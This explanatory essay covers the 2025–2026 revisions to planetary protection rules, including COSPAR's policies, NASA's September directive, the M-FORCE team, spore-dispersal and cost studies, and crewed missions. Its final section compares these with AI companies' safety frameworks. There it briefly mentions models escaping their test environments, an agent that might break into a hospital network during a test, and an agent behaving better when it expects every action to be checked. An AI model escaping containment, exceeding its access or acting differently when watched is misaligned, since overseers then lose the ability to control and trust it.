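When COSPAR revised its whole policy in 2024, it left the rules for the outer solar system unchanged because the Panel wanted to wait for "full consensus". COSPAR says this had to include scientific publication, review by other scientists, and the Panel's own discussion of the results. The Panel discussed changes to these rules at open meetings in London in April 2024 and Cologne in April 2025. It endorsed the new text on 6 October 2025, and the Bureau approved it a month later.

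The new rules, under which icy worlds need strict controls by default, do not apply to spacecraft already in flight or in advanced development. Teams therefore do not have to redesign nearly finished hardware, but a mission can fly under rules that scientists now consider out of date.

The process gave outsiders time to find mistakes before the rules took effect. It couldn't guarantee that the scientists were right, since they had also broadly agreed in 1981 that the moons of the outer planets were of little biological interest. It was also easier to be patient about icy worlds than it is about Mars, where governments want to send people.

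### NASA's September directive

For Mars, NASA set the direction first and asked for the full assessment afterwards. Isaacman's directive, which Cowing published on 29 September 2026, has four main parts:

- NASA will "immediately initiate a return" to a limit of 1 in 10,000 per mission, as a baseline during a wider assessment.
- The planetary protection officer will review NASA's requirements for every body it explores and deliver recommendations by December 2026.
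- Missions "actively searching for evidence of life in target regions" will keep their existing requirements.
- NASA will consult COSPAR and other partners as appropriate, "without presuming commitments or timelines".

Isaacman wants to replace "procedure-heavy, prescriptive bioburden rules" with models of how microbes leave a spacecraft, travel and survive. He expects this to let NASA explore faster, produce more science and prepare for human missions. Because models can account for the landing site, the change could make the rules more accurate as well as more convenient.

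The directive's account of history is less convincing. Its "return" restores the number from 1964 but not the much stricter standard of that time, which limited the chance of carrying even one living organism.

Isaacman also writes that NASA is at the end of the "original 50-year" period of biological exploration. Doran and Olson-Francis describe the Mars period as "rolling", because COSPAR counts 50 years from each launch, so the period for a lander launched in 2028 would end in 2078. In the early 1960s the period was only 20 years, but planners expected 100 missions in that time. More than 60 missions have since set out for Mars, about 24 have reached its vicinity, and 10 have landed softly.

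If the aim is to let scientists finish a first search, the number of missions is a better guide than the number of years, and by that measure the search is far from complete. But Isaacman is not alone in doubting the 50-year period, as Doran and Olson-Francis also ask whether COSPAR should revise it.

The exemption for missions that search for life is sensible but too narrow. It keeps a mission's own microbes out of its instruments, but not those an earlier spacecraft left at the same site. Europe's Rosalind Franklin rover, which will look for signs of life, is due to leave Earth in 2028 and land in 2030, according to Cowing. If a dirtier cargo lander had landed nearby first, the rover's cleanliness would be less useful. NASA could fix this by also keeping the stricter rules at any site where a later mission is likely to search for life.

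#### What "further reduce" means

After setting the baseline, Isaacman adds that NASA aims "to further reduce this threshold", depending on science, reliability data and the agency's goals. Read literally, this means a stricter limit, such as 1 in 100,000. Blizovsky (2026) interprets it that way in *לקראת משימות מאוישות* ("Towards Crewed Missions"), published on the Israeli science site Hayadan.

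The literal reading fits the directive's mention of reliability data, because a more dependable spacecraft could meet a lower limit. But it fits the rest of the directive poorly, because Isaacman complains that the rules became more conservative over time and wants to speed up exploration. He may have meant that NASA should reduce the burden on missions.

Twenty missions that each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of contaminating Mars would have a combined risk of about 0.02%. If the limit were loosened to 1 in 1,000 per mission, the combined risk would be about 2%. NASA should say which limit it intends before engineers start designing to it.

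### An unfinished model and the M-FORCE team

NASA's planetary protection office already wanted a probabilistic approach before the directive. In January 2026, Benardini, Lalime and Spry told COSPAR's Panel, in *Enabling Mars Exploration Through a Risk Informed Decision Framework*, that spore limits were inadequate for crewed missions, for missions that make supplies from Martian materials, and for robotic craft with more than 1,500 square metres of surface. Because the limit on total spores is fixed, these large craft must be cleaner per square metre than smaller ones.

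But much of the proposed replacement did not exist yet. NASA had a Viking-era version of the Coleman-Sagan formula. Benardini and colleagues still wanted new models of the Martian atmosphere and geology, of the spacecraft's materials, and of how microbes move, die and multiply on Mars. They also had not settled what value to use for the probability of growth. NASA adopted a limit on the chance of contamination before it had an up-to-date way to calculate that chance for Mars.

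NASA set up a temporary team called M-FORCE to supply many of the missing numbers. *NASA Establishes Mars Forward Operational Risk and Contamination Evaluation (M-FORCE) Tiger Team* (Cowing, 2026) reproduces the call for members, which came out a month before the directive. The team was to use more than 60 years of Martian data to revise the likely ranges for release, survival and growth, and to check the effectiveness of the cleaning methods inherited from Viking. Its task covered orbiters and landers that do not look for life, and NASA scheduled the work for September to November.

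The eight outside members include a law professor and specialists in microbiology and planetary science (Cowing, 2026, *M-FORCE Tiger Team Meets To Modernize Planetary Protection*). A steering committee of NASA staff guides them. The team reports to the Administrator first, and NASA promises to release the final findings "once approved". No findings appear to have been published by early December.

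The team has relevant expertise, but NASA settled part of the question in advance by asking for a "performance-based, probabilistic approach". M-FORCE was mainly working out how to apply one. NASA also wants the result "aligned with the agency's ambitions for accelerated exploration". Scientists can still produce honest estimates under such instructions. It would be reassuring if NASA published the full report, even if M-FORCE found some risks to be higher than expected, and left time for criticism before changing any requirements. Three months is very short for a subject in which past estimates have differed widely.

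### COSPAR's second route for Mars

On the day Cowing published the directive, COSPAR's Panel endorsed its own change to the rules for Mars after a year of consultation (Cowing, 2026, *COSPAR Panel On Planetary Protection Endorses Proposed Update*). Under the change, a mission could either meet the existing spore limits or use a probabilistic risk assessment to show that its chance of causing a contamination event was no more than 1 in 10,000 over the 50-year period.

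The Mars proposal also had published research behind it. *The COSPAR Planetary Protection Policy For Robotic Missions To Mars* (Cowing, 2025) presents a review of current knowledge that had appeared in a scientific journal a year earlier. Early in 2026, however, Doran and Olson-Francis called the ideas "very much work in progress" and not yet a consensus. They said the probabilistic approach left room for "creative solutions to accommodate crewed missions", and also mentioned possibly removing the special category for missions that look for life.

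The change needs the Bureau's approval, and COSPAR does not appear to have announced a decision by early December.

Keeping both routes lets teams with ordinary landers go on using the simpler spore count. But a team that fails one test can try the other. Suppose each test wrongly passes 5% of unsafe missions, and the errors are unrelated. A team allowed to try both has a chance of being wrongly passed of:

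1 − 0.95² ≈ 0.098

That nearly doubles the error rate. COSPAR could reduce the problem by asking teams to choose a route early and explain any later switch.

### Whether microbes spread from a lander

A new model of how spores disperse, summarised in *Dispersal of Bacterial Spores Away From Spacecraft on the Martian Surface* (Cowing, 2026), supports looser rules, at least for dry ground. The researchers assumed that a landing throws 100 living spores 100 metres up, that the spores then settle, and that all of them stay alive until a later mission collects them. They calculated the chance of finding one spore in a sample of about two square centimetres.

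| Wind | Where the sample comes from | Chance of finding a spore |
|---|---|---|
| None | Within 10 metres | Up to about 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 metre per second | 20 metres downwind | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 metre per second | 500 metres downwind | 1 in 20 million |
| 10 metres per second | 7 kilometres downwind | About 1 in a billion or less |

A rover that drives at right angles to the plume would find no spores unless vibrations from its arm shook more loose. The researchers conclude that false positives from dispersed spores are very unlikely.

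Assuming that every spore survives makes the estimate cautious, because sunlight on Mars kills exposed microbes. But assuming only 100 spores makes it less cautious, because a lander may carry up to 300,000 on its exposed surfaces and could shed them over years of driving and drilling. If 10,000 came off at landing, the chances in the table would be up to 100 times higher.

The study also concerns the chance of finding a spore in a small sample, which is much lower than the chance of a spore reaching a habitable place. A damp patch of one hectare has about 50 million times the area of the sample. If the patch were seven kilometres downwind and spores fell at the density in the last row, the chance of at least one landing on it would be up to about 5%. That spore would still have to survive and get into the damp soil. The study is therefore good evidence that a careful rover can collect clean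 samples, but weak evidence that landers near special regions are harmless.

Research on human microbes supports more caution. *Beyond Extremophiles* (Cowing, 2026) describes experiments in which researchers exposed three gut bacteria, *Enterococcus faecalis*, *Escherichia coli* and *Serratia liquefaciens*, to low pressure, air rich in carbon dioxide, and perchlorate, a toxic salt found in Martian soil. *E. faecalis* coped best. It responded by adjusting ordinary stress defences, so a microbe may not need special adaptations to persist in some Martian conditions.

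The combined stresses mostly had "antagonistic" effects, which usually means they did less damage together than their separate effects would predict. If the same is true of survival on Mars, multiplying separate survival rates would underestimate the risk. None of the three species forms spores, so the standard spore test would probably miss them all.

These conditions were milder than those on the open surface of Mars, where bacteria also face ultraviolet light, extreme cold and dryness. The experiments suggest that a model for crewed missions should include ordinary human microbes and test stresses in combination, but they do not show that gut bacteria could colonise the planet.

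### What cleanliness costs

The existing rules have added little to the cost of ESA's missions, which weakens Isaacman's case for faster exploration. *Testing The Hypothesis, 'Planetary Protection Is Expensive' From The ESA Perspective* (Cowing, 2026) reports ESA's review of its missions since 1985. Missions in Categories I and II needed no extra investment or staff. Planetary protection made up less than 1% of the mission's cost for orbiters around Mars and icy worlds, and up to about 5% for Mars landers.

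According to Blizovsky, the estimate includes staff, investments, design and operations, and consumables. ESA did not calculate a separate share for restricted sample returns, because safety is part of the whole mission.

The study is good evidence against the claim that cleaning makes ordinary robotic missions unaffordable. However, ESA was assessing its own work and could only count missions it had pursued. The 5% therefore leaves out losses such as a rover for a special region that a team never proposed because sterilising it would be too difficult. The figures also do not predict the cost for a crewed spacecraft.

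### The pressure from crewed missions

In March 2026, Isaacman announced Ignition, a set of initiatives to speed up NASA's missions and focus the agency on human exploration of the Moon and Mars. *NASA's Ignition Sequence Has Begun* (Cartier, 2026) quotes him as wanting to "clear away needless obstacles that impede progress". The directive on planetary protection came six months later.

Crews present a problem that the current rules cannot solve. In slides from 2024, NASA calls astronauts "biogenerators" and describes the threat of forward contamination as orders of magnitude greater than for robotic missions. COSPAR has had guidelines for crewed missions since 2008, but they are too general to guide engineers. NASA has also cancelled its interim directive on human missions to Mars. In the January presentation by Benardini and colleagues, the contamination goal for crews was still undetermined.

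COSPAR's policy states that goals "should not be relaxed to accommodate a human mission", although the methods may differ. Letting a crew use a model instead of a spore count changes the method, but raising the permitted risk because no crewed mission could meet the existing limit changes the goal. Officials who raise the limit should admit that they are accepting more contamination in return for the benefits of sending people.

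Restricting where people go could limit the damage. In December 2025, a National Academies committee planned to study a report that called for urgent changes to the policy and suggested "human exploration zones" (National Academies, 2025). Crews might then work in one area while only robots entered others to keep them clean, though wind would still blow dust across the boundary.

The rules could also be relaxed once the most vulnerable research is finished. *Preliminary Findings of the Mars Science Scope* (Cowing, 2026) describes an international group that is ranking the investigations robots should carry out before people arrive. The group is asking which studies a human presence would affect and which features of Mars would change most. Completing the investigations on such a list would be a better reason to relax the rules than the end of a 50-year period, because it would show that scientists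 had done the work the period was meant to protect.

Few people appear to have publicly supported or opposed the directive by name. The Panel's proposal is the closest to support because it uses the same limit, but it also keeps the spore limits. Blizovsky raises the most important doubt, which is how anyone will check that the models represent real conditions and include enough uncertainty, since no mission can land 10,000 times to test them.

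### How AI companies changed their own rules

AI companies write their own safety frameworks, so the company that proposes relaxing a rule usually also approves the change and benefits from it. In 2025 and 2026, companies both tightened and relaxed their frameworks.

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers it tracked under its Preparedness Framework, saying its rules on model behaviour and political use would cover it instead. That September, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework. Both companies could read the same published research, so the difference probably reflected judgement more than new evidence.

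OpenAI's revision also allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised that it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it dropped an earlier commitment to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. It argued that pausing while others continued could leave less careful developers in the lead, and that some protections required action by governments and the rest of the industry. It also promised regular risk reports, with outside review of some. Anthropic's leadership and board made the decision without needing outside approval.

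Competition is a different kind of reason to relax a rule than new knowledge. Better wind data could show that Mars is harder to contaminate than scientists thought. A rival's careless release may make a company's caution less effective, but it does not make the company's own model safer. The loss of effectiveness is a reasonable argument for relaxing safeguards against a criminal who wants help with a cyberattack, since the criminal will simply use the least protected model. But it is a poor argument for relaxing safeguards on an agent that might break into a hospital's network during a test, because a second careless developer would add to the harm.

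Companies have also tightened their rules in response to evidence, as OpenAI did after its models escaped from their test environments. Developers can learn from incidents much faster than space agencies can, because they can examine records of what an agent did. Nobody has searched the ground around every Mars lander for Earth bacteria, so the lack of known contamination is weak evidence that the rules have worked.

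A hospital could use its records to relax controls gradually. Suppose staff confirm every appointment an AI agent moves, and find no harmful mistakes in 3,000 moves. If later moves are similar, the hospital can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 will cause harm. At 5,000 moves a month, there could still be up to about five harmful mistakes a month. The hospital might therefore stop confirming changes to routine check-ups but keep confirming changes to cancer appointments.

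Someone outside the project should review the figures before the change. Staff should also keep checking a random sample of the agent's moves, in case it behaved better when it expected every move to be checked. If the supplier installs a new model, the hospital should restore the old controls and start counting again.
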